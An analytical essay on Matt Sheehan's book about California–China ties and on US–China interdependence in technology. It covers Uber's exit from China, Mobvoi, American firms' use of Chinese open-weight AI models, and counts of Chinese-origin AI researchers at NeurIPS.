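# Matt Sheehan's The Transpacific Experiment and US–China interdependence in AI

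## The book and its account of California's ties with China

*The Transpacific Experiment: How China and California Collaborate and Compete for Our Future* is a work of reportage by the American journalist and researcher Matt Sheehan. Counterpoint Press published it in August 2019. Sheehan describes how students, engineers, investors, companies and ideas moved between California and China in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. He also describes the backlash that followed, first in Californian towns and on campuses and then in Washington. Technology is only one of his subjects, but he has worked on it ever since. In the book, he already puts artificial intelligence (AI), 5G networks and quantum computing at the center of competition between the two countries.

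A technology ecosystem consists of a place's companies, investors, universities and engineers. Interdependence means that each country's technology industry relies on people, money, ideas or products from the other, and decoupling is the deliberate cutting of those ties by governments or companies. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* uses "decoupling" more loosely, for the overall drift apart of the two ecosystems, whether the moves behind it are direct or indirect. The narrower sense suits Sheehan's story better because it excludes the cases he describes in which separation came about simply because companies failed abroad.

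Sheehan grew up in Palo Alto, in Silicon Valley. He told Ina O'Murchu, in the podcast *The Transpacific Experiment With Matt Sheehan*, that he knew almost nothing about China when a summer job took him to Beijing in 2008. Two years later he moved to a "high-tech development zone" in Xi'an where, as Sheehan (2021) recalled, semiconductor firms had closed their offices once the subsidies ran out and letters were coming off the innovation center's sign. This fitted what he had grown up hearing, that innovation needs personal freedom and governments only get in the way. China's rise over the next decade upset that belief. According to his DigiChina profile, he lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016 and was the WorldPost's first China correspondent. He then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, which has since stopped publishing. In 2021 he joined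 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he is now a senior fellow.

The book originated in 2013, when a broken ankle and a visa problem kept Sheehan in the Bay Area. He found that the stories he had been following in China were turning up in his hometown, starting with Chinese families buying houses there.

### Six sectors and one arc

Sheehan covers higher education, technology, Hollywood, green investment, real estate and local politics, following particular people in each. The reviewer in The World of Chinese's *Booklist* column and the publisher, Counterpoint Press, both emphasize these people. Tim Lin graduates from a Californian university and founds College Daily, a popular account on the messaging app WeChat for Chinese students abroad. Li Zhifei leaves Google and starts the company Mobvoi in Beijing. Rex Parris, the Republican mayor of a struggling city in Los Angeles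 County, courts the Chinese electric-vehicle maker BYD, hoping it will build a bus factory there. Alex Chen campaigns among Chinese immigrants for Donald Trump. Sheehan also joins a busload of wealthy Chinese house-hunters and visits Hengdian, a town in Zhejiang province full of film sets.

Portraits like these are good evidence of people's motives but don't show how many people share them. At the book's launch, recorded in Pandaily's *Ep. 50* (2019), the interviewer Rui Ma tentatively recalled that 70 or 80 percent of Chinese students now go home after studying in America. Sheehan answered that there were "no great numbers on it", but that the direction was clear. He explained the change by the opportunities in China. A Chinese student who finished a technical PhD in the 1980s or 1990s often had nowhere in China to use it. By the 2010s, an engineer with Google on his résumé could go back,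 raise money almost at once and run his own company, while staying in America might mean a comfortable job with little room to advance.

The "experiment" of the title is the unplanned spread of US–China relations into schools, neighborhoods, startups and films. Those relations had long been a matter for leaders like Nixon and Mao, or for companies shipping goods from distant factories. In Asia Society's *China and California* (2019), an interview from the week before the book's publication, Sheehan called the experiment the largest ever run in "grassroots superpower diplomacy". It was an open question whether this closer contact would produce a synthesis or more tension.

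Sheehan finds roughly the same sequence in every sector. After 2008, American institutions were short of money and China had it. Universities are the clearest case. Sheehan said on The China Project's *Matt Sheehan on California's role in U.S.-China relations* that they could not reverse the financial crisis or the long decline in public funding, and that China was the most promising alternative source of income. The money brought high hopes that Chinese students would absorb American values or settle in the United States for good, and that Chinese investors would help pay for the affordable housing that Californian cities would not fund. Local friction followed, as Californian students worried that universities were selling off freshman places and residents asked why absent buyers owned the house next door. Finally, national politicians took up the complaints.

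The turn to federal control came in 2018, when Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which widened the government's screening of foreign investment, including Chinese money in Silicon Valley. Around the same time, the State Department began restricting visas for Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields. Sheehan told the Asia Society that 2012 to 2016 had been something of a free-for-all, with mayors, university presidents and companies each running their own China policy and almost no federal oversight, before Washington sharply tightened control. He also put some of the blame on California, which had underinvested in its universities, housing and blue-collar industries and so found Chinese money hard to refuse. Too few people, in his view, had asked whether ordinary Californians would benefit.

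The arc fits some sectors better than others. Universities go through every stage of it. Silicon Valley, however, was not desperate for cash, and Sheehan himself described the American and Chinese technology markets in 2017 as awash in funding. In film, the Chinese government controlled Hollywood's access through a quota on foreign films. In 2012 it raised the quota from 20 films a year to 34, and Hollywood took more than half of the Chinese box office. Chinese studios then won back much of the audience with blockbusters. American worries about who controlled the content of films also played a role, but Hollywood's position in China declined in good part because Chinese films improved.

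### Silicon Valley's China paradox

Sheehan had made a more specific argument about technology two years before the book, in MacroPolo's *Silicon Valley's China Paradox* (2017). He argued that people, money and ideas were crossing the Pacific more freely than ever, but that companies mostly failed in the other country's market. Baidu and Tencent had set up AI laboratories in the United States, American technology executives were taking jobs at Chinese rivals, venture capitalists from each country were looking for startups in the other, and American app developers were studying WeChat. Yet apart from Apple, virtually every consumer-facing Silicon Valley giant that had entered China had either lost to local competitors or run into regulatory, legal or political barriers. Chinese companies met far fewer obstacles in America but mostly failed there too. Alibaba, for example, sold its American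 shopping site, 11 Main, a year after its debut.

The divide had different causes on each side. The Chinese government first blocked foreign websites as a practical way to control information. It later turned the practice into a doctrine, "cyber sovereignty", under which each state has the right to control its own internet. By then it could point to a thriving domestic internet and to Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. The problem for Chinese companies in America was more commercial.

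In Sheehan's account, China's blocking of foreign companies helped cause the flow of people and money, which makes the paradox less puzzling. He told O'Murchu that the blocking gave Chinese companies a partly protected home market where they could grow before foreign giants could crush them, and that this market was big enough to attract heavy investment and draw engineers back from overseas. The essay opens with the example of Mobvoi, which built a "Chinese Siri" while Google was blocked and then took investment from Google.

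The exchange of people and ideas was also uneven. Silicon Valley took in people from everywhere but paid little attention to foreign ideas, while Chinese companies eagerly adopted ideas from abroad but made little room for foreign engineers. A product manager who had worked in both places described the difference to Sheehan as egocentrism versus ethnocentrism.

In 2017, Sheehan advised American policymakers to show "patient confidence". He thought that shutting out Chinese companies to force China to open its market would almost certainly backfire, because Chinese leaders would rather accept two closed markets than admit platforms they saw as an existential threat. He allowed for blocking acquisitions that endangered national security.

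In a talk in autumn 2018, Sheehan set the paradox in a longer history by dividing the relationship into four phases (East-West Center, 2018). In the first, "dependence", from about 1994 to 2001, people, money and ideas flowed only from America to China. In the second, "copycat competition", from 2002 to 2014, Chinese founders modeled companies on American ones, and some of them won. Alibaba, which few took seriously at first, drove eBay out of China within four years. The third phase, "segmentation and synergy", from 2014 to 2017, is the paradox. He called the fourth, then just beginning, a "technology cold war". It combined efforts to separate the two ecosystems, competition between American and Chinese companies in countries such as India and Brazil, and a race in frontier technologies.

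These four labels come from the talk. The book also covers the eBay episode, which Sheehan treats, according to Kirkus Reviews, as the first time a Chinese internet company beat its American rival head to head. The dates are rough. *Silicon Valley's China Paradox*, an undated set of slides by Sheehan, has only three phases, the last running from 2014 to "Present", and he told O'Murchu that the paradox lasted from about 2010 to 2017 or 2018.

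In both the slides and the 2018 talk, Sheehan lists old questions about China that recent years had reversed. One was whether Chinese companies could innovate under censorship. In the slides, he replaces it with whether American companies can keep up with Chinese innovation, but in the talk the new question is whether Chinese government support gives Chinese companies an unfair edge. The slides don't mention a cold war, so they are presumably the earlier version. If so, the question shifted from admiration for Chinese companies to grievance against them.

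In an August 2019 interview with Mercy Kuo for *The Diplomat*, Sheehan said that the combination of rich ties at the ground level and growing divides at the top "couldn't hold forever". It could give way to integration or separation. Many people had expected integration, with American companies finally succeeding in China and Chinese companies reaching users around the world. Sheehan instead saw separation happening as the US government restricted investment, student visas and research partnerships. Separation would cut the ties on the ground until they matched the division between the companies.

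It is less clear that the paradox was bound to break. In 2017 Sheehan had called the same arrangement a "new equilibrium", so his later claim that it was unstable looks at least partly like hindsight. The causes he gave were political. He told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in September 2019 that Americans had not taken China seriously as a technological power and were startled to find how far it had caught up. The US government, he said, then began to handle technology much as the Chinese government always had, as a matter of national security that called for hands-on control. A calmer government might have tolerated the mismatch for longer.

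Sheehan's account of how the ties would weaken is more useful, because it can be checked against later evidence. Money was the easiest to cut. The new restrictions did not have to stop every investment, because American startups became wary of taking any Chinese money, and the flow fell "off a cliff". Visa limits had a real but much smaller effect on the movement of people. Ideas would be the hardest to separate, because researchers publish so much of their work openly. If he was right, no government could start or stop decoupling all at once. Other analysts held similar views. In a June 2018 commentary that drew on Sheehan's work, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2018) called for a "managed interdependence" with China. Four years later, the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022) described a partial decoupling as well underway, with Washington more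 likely to do too much than too little.

### What the reviewers wanted

Reviewers liked the portraits. The two with serious complaints both praised the chapter on Mayor Parris and BYD, but felt that Sheehan never reached a verdict. Sheehan asks whether it is better to accept "messy engagement" or to hold to the "moral high ground", and the reviewer for The World of Chinese, a magazine Sheehan had once written for, objected that he never gets past the first option. The same reviewer found no prescriptions in the book, "or even general principles", for encouraging the kind of engagement it describes.

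Sheehan had been using this question in teaching. In his slides, he presents it as the fundamental one in dealing with "an ethically unsavory government" and uses Google as an example. In 2006 its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, defended its censored service by arguing that not serving Chinese users at all would be worse. Google pulled out in 2010. Sheehan then leaves students to debate what Mark Zuckerberg should do about Facebook. That works in a classroom, but readers of a 300-page book could reasonably expect the author to give his own answer.

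China Books Review's *People's Republic of California* is more critical. The reviewer is disappointed that Sheehan declines to give a "precise cost-benefit calculation" because he thinks it is too early to tell. The reviewer's larger criticism is that Sheehan underrates what an authoritarian partner can do to a free society. He records the compromises that Silicon Valley and Hollywood were willing to make for access to China, but does not conclude that, as China grows more influential and more authoritarian, it risks warping "ill-prepared free societies in its image". The reviewer also faults him for noticing that WeChat is a more insular echo chamber than Facebook or Twitter but saying little about how it exposes new American citizens to manipulation by Chinese censors, and for portraying College Daily favorably though *The New Yorker* had raised concerns about its journalism.

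In the interview with Kuo, published the same month as the book, Sheehan did take a position, saying that the right approach was "somewhere in the middle". He argued that Americans should be vigilant toward the Chinese government and should identify and address cases where Chinese institutions had taken advantage of American openness. He also said they should keep working with Chinese people and institutions, because American competitiveness and security depended on it and because climate change, nuclear proliferation and the dangers of new technologies made cooperation unavoidable.

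This meets the first complaint, more or less. It is a general principle, even if he gave it to an interviewer and a reader of the book alone might miss it. It doesn't meet the second. Sheehan's case for engagement rests on competitiveness and security, and the reviewer was asking about values: what should an American company or university refuse to do, even at the cost of losing China? The middle course also depends on telling the Chinese government apart from Chinese people and institutions, and Sheehan's own reporting shows how hard that can be. He described the Communist Party to the National Committee as the gatekeeper of the country's market and internet, able to extract concessions from any company that wants to come in. In the 2017 essay he had gone further and argued that the party could use that access to drive a wedge between American internet companies and their own government.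 He had most of the material for the reviewer's argument and stopped short of making it. (The review, for its part, demands "principled solutions" and offers none.)

A year after the book, Sheehan (2020) came closer to the subject by tracing how Silicon Valley's unease about China had shifted from censorship to state surveillance, with the mass internment of Uyghurs as the gravest case. But this account still concerned what the Chinese state does to people in China, while the reviewer had been worried about Americans.

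## What the company cases show, from Uber China to open-weight models

Sheehan's paradox is that people, money and ideas crossed the Pacific but companies mostly did not. Uber is a good test of the claim about companies because it had rich Chinese backers, was willing to lose a great deal of money, and was never blocked by the Chinese government as Google and Facebook had been. It still sold its Chinese business within three years.

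### Uber's attempt on China

Uber started in Shanghai in late 2013, according to *Uber China Faces a Massive Challenge in the China Market* (van den Heever, 2016), though Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, dated the entry to February 2014. It operated through a separate subsidiary, Uber China, which took Chinese investment but stayed majority American-owned. The search company Baidu led the subsidiary's second funding round, joined by China Minsheng Bank and CITIC Securities. Kalanick said in January 2016 that Chinese investors had put in almost $2 billion, after a valuation of $7 billion.

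Baidu had its own reasons to back Uber, as it was the only one of China's three internet giants that had not already backed a ride-hailing company (Fortune, 2016). Tencent had backed Didi Dache and Alibaba had backed Kuaidi Dache. Those two companies merged in February 2015 into what became Didi Chuxing, so Uber's rival had both giants behind it. The investment firm Hillhouse Capital estimated that the market they were competing for, China, accounted for about 70 percent of the world's on-demand trips in early 2016, against about 10 percent for North America.

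A ride-hailing service gets more useful as it grows, because more drivers mean shorter waits, which attract more passengers, who attract more drivers. Uber and Didi both tried to buy that growth with subsidies. Sheehan recalled at his book launch that for a while rides around the cities were free and "it was heaven for a little bit" (Pandaily). Kalanick admitted to losing more than $1 billion a year. He claimed that Didi was spending $70 to $80 million a week, which a Didi representative called "outright untrue".

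The companies also disagreed about how far Uber trailed Didi, though Uber was well behind on every estimate. In January 2016, Kalanick claimed that Uber had 30 to 35 percent of the market. A report by the consultancy Analysys International the previous October had put Uber at 16.2 percent and Didi at 83.2 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *In Didi Chuxing, Uber finally met its match* (2016) put the split for the first quarter of 2016 at about 8 percent to 85.

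On August 1, 2016, Uber agreed to sell its Chinese business to Didi. The business had 800 employees and was completing 40 million rides a week in 60 cities. Press reports of the Didi stake Uber received range from 17 to 20 percent, partly because the Los Angeles Times figure of 20 percent included the shares of Uber China's other backers. The prospectus for Uber's stock-market listing, Uber (2019), puts Uber's own stake at about 18.8 percent. Didi also agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's global business.

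The sale ended Uber's operations in China and left each company with a stake in the other. The arrangement was lopsided. A 2019 Reuters commentary carried by Zawya noted that Uber had no seat on Didi's board, despite initially owning nearly a fifth of the company, and faced restrictions on selling its stakes in foreign partners. Uber's share of Didi had fallen to an estimated 15.4 percent by September 2018 and was 12.8 percent in June 2021, when Didi filed to list in New York (Fortune, 2021). Within days of the listing, Chinese regulators opened a cybersecurity review of Didi and ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange the next year. Uber had kept a financial interest in the Chinese market, but its value depended on Chinese government decisions that Uber could not influence.

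### Why Uber lost

In *The Real Losers of Uber's Exit From China* (2016), Minxin Pei, a professor of government at Claremont McKenna College, attributed Uber's exit to policy. He argued that Beijing had decided not to let any foreign company dominate China's information industry. The Communist Party feared losing control of information, wanted the profits to stay at home, and had learned from Edward Snowden's leaks that American technology could give Washington a way in. It had therefore used regulations to shield private Chinese companies while they grew. Pei thought this policy had succeeded in every case so far.

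This works well for Google and Facebook, but a government barrier is harder to identify in Uber's case, and Pei does not name any measure aimed at the company. Fortune wrote that Uber had met no overt government discrimination. It did meet opposition from Tencent, a Didi investor that also owned WeChat. Uber's public accounts on WeChat went down three times in 2015, and by August Uber had disappeared from the service altogether. This was a serious handicap because people could order a Didi car from inside WeChat, but a commercial rival imposed it. A ChinaFile contributor called the contest "a fair fight", then corrected this to say that both companies were free to fight dirty.

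The best evidence for Pei is the timing of the rules. Ride-hailing had been in a legal grey area for years, and a government draft of October 2015 pointed towards an outright ban. The final rules, issued four days before the sale, legalized the business but required licenses. According to *Uber Sells China Operations to Didi Chuxing* (2016), a news story reposted on a logistics blog, they also banned fares below cost. That pricing rule applied to both companies but would have hurt Uber more, since subsidies were its main means of catching up with Didi's larger network. But the companies are unlikely to have negotiated a deal of this size in four days, so the final rules probably didn't prompt the talks, though both companies may have anticipated them.

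Sheehan said at the launch that Google in the early 2000s could "just throw up a website" and become a global company, and that Facebook didn't have to adapt much either. Newer services need local knowledge because they have to manage a fleet of drivers or put scooters on the streets. He gave this as a reason to expect local companies to do well in places such as Southeast Asia. The reasoning extends naturally to Uber's defeat in China, though he didn't quite make that connection himself.

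Robert Salomon, who teaches international management at New York University, drew a similar lesson in *Why Uber Couldn't Crack China* (2016). He thought Uber's mistake was to enter China alone when it could have joined a company like Didi from the start. This understates Baidu's role, but Baidu had no ride-hailing business that Uber could learn from.

Others denied that Uber had lost. William Bao Bean, an investor in Shanghai, said that Uber was the first international internet company not to lose in China and had "fought to a draw" (China Speakers Bureau's *Facebook´s China competitors make real money*). Jeffrey Towson of Peking University guessed that Uber's plan A had been to win and its plan B to sell to Didi from a strong position. On paper they had a point, since by Salomon's count Uber had lost more than $2 billion, and it came away with shares worth $6 or $7 billion. But both were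 judging what Uber got for leaving, which is compatible with any explanation of why it had to leave, including Pei's.

So the real disagreement is between Pei and Sheehan, and better records could help settle it. Pei's case would be much stronger if officials fined Uber's drivers or impounded their cars at a higher rate than Didi's. Data on whether passengers and drivers still preferred Didi in cities where the two services charged the same would bear on Sheehan's case. It would also help to know whether a Chinese challenger with as much money as Uber would also have failed. If so, Uber's nationality would matter less than Didi's head start.

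For a rough comparison, Uber gave up its own operations in two more regions in early 2018. It sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab for 30 percent of that company and merged its Russian business into a joint venture with Yandex, keeping 38 percent. Beijing had no say in either deal, which suggests that a strong local rival and a costly price war can be enough to drive Uber out. But local knowledge can't fully explain Uber's exits, because the company estimated that it led the ride-hailing market in every major region where it still operated, most of them far from San Francisco. SoftBank, which held stakes in several of the competing companies, may also have had an interest in ending the competition between them.

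On this evidence, Didi's larger network and its backers' money probably explain most of what happened. Pei's claim is about what Beijing would have allowed if Uber had been winning, and Uber never came close enough to test it. Beijing's treatment of Didi over data security in 2021 gives him some support, because a government that would do that to a Chinese company would hardly have let an American one control data on where hundreds of millions of people travel.

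### The contest moves to other countries

After 2016, Uber and Didi competed again outside China. Sheehan said at his book launch that Uber took its own brand into each new country, while Didi invested in the biggest local company, gave it money or technology, and left it to compete with Uber. Didi backed 99 in Brazil and Ola in India. He thought Chinese companies did this because they remembered being scrappy local upstarts and knew how hard such companies are to beat. He also repeated a rule of thumb, which he warned might not hold, that Silicon Valley would dominate rich countries and Chinese companies would have an edge in places like Southeast Asia.

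This description was already out of date for Brazil, where Didi had bought 99 outright in 2018, the year before he spoke. To do so, according to Zawya, Didi gave up options on Uber shares that would have restricted its investments outside Asia, so the cross-ownership had included some restraint on competition. Efrati and Sullivan, in *The New Global Order in Ride Hailing*, also found that Didi was both funding Uber's rivals and entering markets directly, from Brazil to sub-Saharan Africa. By 2021 Didi had 15 million drivers, compared with Uber's 5 million a year earlier, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *How DiDi Chuxing Adapts to Latin America's Era of Digital Platforms* (2024). The same study treats Didi's success in Latin America as a departure from earlier Chinese investment there in mining and big infrastructure projects.

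Sheehan's broader claim has held up better than the rule of thumb. *How Silicon Valley Views China Across Five Dimensions* (MacroPolo, 2020) charts Silicon Valley's views of China over the previous decade. Sheehan says the charts are his own judgment, based on hundreds of interviews. Until about 2017, interest in China as a market and worry about Chinese competitors rose together, because Americans met those competitors only inside China. By 2019 the two had diverged, because many American companies had given up on the Chinese market while TikTok and Chinese phones were competing with them everywhere "from the United States to Indonesia".

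Food delivery has since followed the same pattern. In 2026 Uber moved to buy the German company Delivery Hero for $14.8 billion, and by November it had secured two thirds of the shares (onvista's *Uber sichert sich zwei Drittel der Anteile an Delivery Hero* (2026)). A July column, 钛媒体's *Uber与美团的代理人战争* (2026) ("The proxy war between Uber and Meituan"), describes the purchase as a defense against Chinese delivery companies. In its opening scene in Riyadh, riders for Keeta, owned by China's Meituan, wait beside riders for Delivery Hero's Talabat. The column may be wrong about Uber's motives, but Meituan and Delivery Hero are clearly competitors. Meituan operates in Riyadh under its own brand, which Sheehan had thought of as the American method.

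### Mobvoi and the use of single cases

Mobvoi's founder, Li Zhifei, returned to China first and an American company invested later, whereas Uber took a whole company there and came out with shares. Li grew up in central China and worked through the country's first dot-com boom. He then took a doctorate in computer science at Johns Hopkins and spent two years at Google applying machine learning to translation. Back in China, he founded Mobvoi with both Chinese and American venture capital, and hired former Microsoft researchers and other ex-Googlers. Its leaders liked to say the company had "Google DNA" (MacroPolo).

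Mobvoi made voice search and then a smartwatch operating system for the Chinese market, which Google could not serve. In 2015 Google bought a minority stake in the company, its first direct investment in a Chinese startup. Soon afterwards, Mobvoi's app store began to take the place of Google's own watch store in China. Mobvoi also started selling watches in the United States in 2016, after raising $2 million on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Google and Uber thus each owned part of a Chinese company in a market where they had no comparable business of their own. Uber had received its shares in exchange for leaving China, whereas Google seems to have hoped that its stake would help it return.

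Mobvoi illustrates the paradox neatly, showing that a government can shut out a company and thereby create an opening for that company's former employee. Uber's case refutes the idea that American internet companies fail in China only when the government bans them. But neither case shows how common its pattern is. For every Li there may be several engineers whose startups failed or who never left California, and they are less likely to be written about.

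The list of American failures has a similar problem. Pei, Salomon and the newspapers name mostly the same companies, nearly all in consumer internet services. Apple, which did well in China and invested $1 billion in Didi in 2016, looks like an exception beside them, but it might not if the list were longer and included hardware makers. Working out how much the Chinese government's hostility mattered would require looking at every American company that tried to succeed in China, in every industry, and at how regulators treated each one.

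### Money, robotaxis and downloaded models

Google's investment in Mobvoi would be harder to repeat now. FIRRMA dealt with Chinese investment in the United States. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has also restricted American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum computing and AI, and Congress put such limits into law that December. The Treasury rule bans investment in AI systems meant for military use or mass surveillance, and in any system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Investors must report deals involving smaller systems, down to 10^23 operations. An American company that bought into a Chinese startup with a large language model would therefore have to at least notify the government, and might be breaking the law. This fits Sheehan's view that money is the easiest tie to cut, although we can't tell from the rule how much Americans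 would have invested without it.

Companies have found ways around the division between the two markets, mostly by working together in other countries. In July 2025 Uber and Baidu, which had earlier invested in Uber, agreed to put Baidu's driverless cars on Uber's app in several markets outside the United States and mainland China. Uber had already begun offering rides in Abu Dhabi in cars from another Chinese company, WeRide. Uber now relies on Chinese technology for these rides, but only in third countries.

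Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are the clearest case of Chinese technology crossing into the United States. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on how widely American companies had adopted Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the adopters include startups and large companies, and the report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The models appeal to these companies because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough for the work.

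Airbnb stands out on the list because it was one of the American companies that Sheehan recorded trying to compete in China in the mid-2010s. It couldn't make a business of renting out rooms there and closed its listings in 2022, yet it can use a Chinese model in California. Sheehan's point about physical services explains why. Uber needed drivers, licenses and the goodwill of officials in 60 cities. The developer of an open-weight model needs none of these, because customers run the model on their own or rented computers. The developer doesn't have to set up an office or even know who the customers are.

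This also reverses the lopsided borrowing of ideas that Sheehan described in 2017, but the reversal is more limited than it looks. TikTok entered the US under the control of its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and in 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell the American business or face a ban. Chinese open-weight models have spread in the US partly because their makers give up control of the product, and often the revenue, once someone downloads it. Less moves in the other direction, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China.

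The chairmen regard the trend as a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them. At least part of this is well justified. Nobody can yet inspect a model's parameters well enough to rule out hidden behavior. Companies that have customized a model and built their software around it are also interdependent in the full sense, because switching would be expensive.

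Still, a Chinese developer has less leverage than a supplier of parts would. It can't recall a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, and Airbnb can keep running that model if relations between the two countries collapse. The developer can withhold the next version, but that matters less if American companies can switch to an open model of similar quality and price. The chairmen's proposal to build one would therefore probably reduce the dependence more than a ban limited to government work. The three companies they name show that some well-known firms depend on Chinese models. Judging the size of that dependence would require knowing what share of American companies' AI work runs on Chinese models, and how much of it they could move within, say, a month.

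## What counts of AI researchers show

Sheehan and his colleagues at MacroPolo counted researchers at NeurIPS, a leading annual AI conference that rejects about three quarters of submitted papers. They wanted to find out how many people had gone home to China, as Li Zhifei did, and how many had stayed in America. They sampled authors with accepted papers and looked up where each had taken a first degree, done graduate study and found work. "Chinese-origin" here means that a researcher's first degree is from a university in China, a rough proxy for having grown up there. If many more authors come from a country than work in it, that country is losing talent.

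The book includes an early count for the most elite papers at NeurIPS 2018, the roughly 1 percent chosen for oral presentation. Sheehan reports that 60 percent of their authors worked or studied at US institutions and 1 percent at Chinese ones, while 9 percent were of Chinese origin. These percentages are based on only 113 authors, according to MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), and all ten of the Chinese-born ones were at American institutions or about to join one. The Chinese-origin share had been 15 percent the year before, so a difference of about seven people made China look much weaker in 2018. In the wider group of authors with accepted papers, about a quarter were Chinese-born, and a third of those were already at Chinese institutions.

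### Three rounds of the Talent Tracker

In 2020 MacroPolo turned the count into the Global AI Talent Tracker, which samples accepted authors in general and treats them as roughly the top fifth of the field. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) presents the first round, which covers 675 authors from the 2019 conference, and its *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) presents the second, which covers the 2022 conference. After MacroPolo closed, The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) applied the tracker's method to the 2025 conference, using 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors.

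| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of Chinese origin | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| At US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Chinese-origin authors still in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

In 2019 the American lead over China depended heavily on researchers from China. MacroPolo estimated what would happen if every Chinese-origin researcher in the United States lost the right to stay and went home. The United States would lose 29 percent of its top-tier researchers, and its lead would shrink by two thirds. Many of them would presumably move to Canada or Europe instead, so the estimate is an upper limit.

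By 2025 more authors worked at Chinese institutions than at American ones. Some of that reversal may reflect who chooses to publish. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion and that Chinese companies are more open with their research, while much of America's best talent now works in secretive labs. The count therefore probably understates American strength by more each year.

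It may also understate how much of that strength comes from China. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai and went to Berkeley at 18 counts as American. Sheehan's book describes how large numbers of Chinese undergraduates came to Californian campuses after 2008, and some of them are now old enough to be publishing. Staff lists give another view of the labs that publish little, but their results vary a lot. Of the 11 researchers whom Mark Zuckerberg named to Meta's new Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, seven were born in China. The Economist looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese institution.

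### The hundred researchers of 2019

The Tracker takes a new sample each time, so it can't show what happened to any particular researcher. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) took the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who were at US institutions and looked up where they were six years later. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of the company researchers were at seven of the largest American technology firms, including Google and Nvidia.

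Losing 13 of 100 people over six years is a loss of about 2.3 percent a year. At that rate, half the group would leave in roughly thirty years. But it's impossible to tell from two dates whether departures were steady. If most of the 13 left in 2024 and 2025, the current rate would be a good deal higher.

A hundred people is also a small sample. If they are representative of all Chinese-origin researchers of this caliber in America in 2019, the 95 percent interval for the share who stayed runs from about 79 to 92 percent. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that more than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later, and that the rate has fallen to about 83 percent for more recent graduates. Both rates are inside the interval,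 so the follow-up doesn't show whether AI researchers have been more inclined to stay than other scientists, though it does rule out a mass exodus from this group.

The count could slightly overstate how many of the researchers are in the United States. MacroPolo's earlier work classified companies by where they were headquartered, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counted as working for an American institution. If Sheehan and Zhuang kept that rule, a few of the 87 might be in China.

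High retention is compatible with fewer new arrivals because the follow-up covered only researchers who were already at US institutions in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang think the United States is keeping most of the researchers it has but having trouble attracting new ones, as more of China's best graduates stay in China. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), a computer science professor at a leading American public university said it was now very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University.

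In 2019, 27 percent of the authors at US institutions were of Chinese origin. They made up about 16 percent of all authors at the conference, a share that had fallen to about 11 percent by 2025, based on The Economist's figures. But NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Unless papers now have far fewer authors, the number of Chinese-origin authors at US institutions has more than doubled. Some of them may have come to America long before they first published at NeurIPS, so this doesn't prove that arrivals are rising. It does suggest that the United States has been getting a shrinking share of a fast-growing pool, which is less alarming than a fall in the number of researchers coming.

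Another figure from The Economist seems to contradict the follow-up. Of the Chinese-origin authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 percent had returned to China in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025. These authors include recent graduates and people who studied in countries other than the United States. Both groups may be more willing to return than a tenured professor in the United States. The two studies also treat people who stop publishing differently. A researcher who joins a secretive lab in San Francisco drops out of The Economist's NeurIPS sample, while one who becomes a professor in Beijing stays in it. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the same people whether or not they still published. The 28 percent is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many return, and the follow-up's 10 percent is probably too low for people finishing their doctorates now. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists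 lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes thousands of researchers in all fields leaving because of larger research budgets in China and American hostility.

### Moonshot and DeepSeek

A simple count weights every researcher equally, but some of the ten who went to China have been very influential. Two founded startups, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars and makes the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang rank some of these models among the best-performing open models in the world.

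Anyone who sees the ties as a danger can fairly say that Yang alone outweighs many of the people who stayed. It is harder to say what the United States should have done about him. Refusing him a visa might have deprived China of a founder, but it would also have deprived Carnegie Mellon of the research he did there. Persuading him to stay would have required a better offer than running his own company in a market he knew. Some American startups use his models, so the United States also got some benefit from his return.

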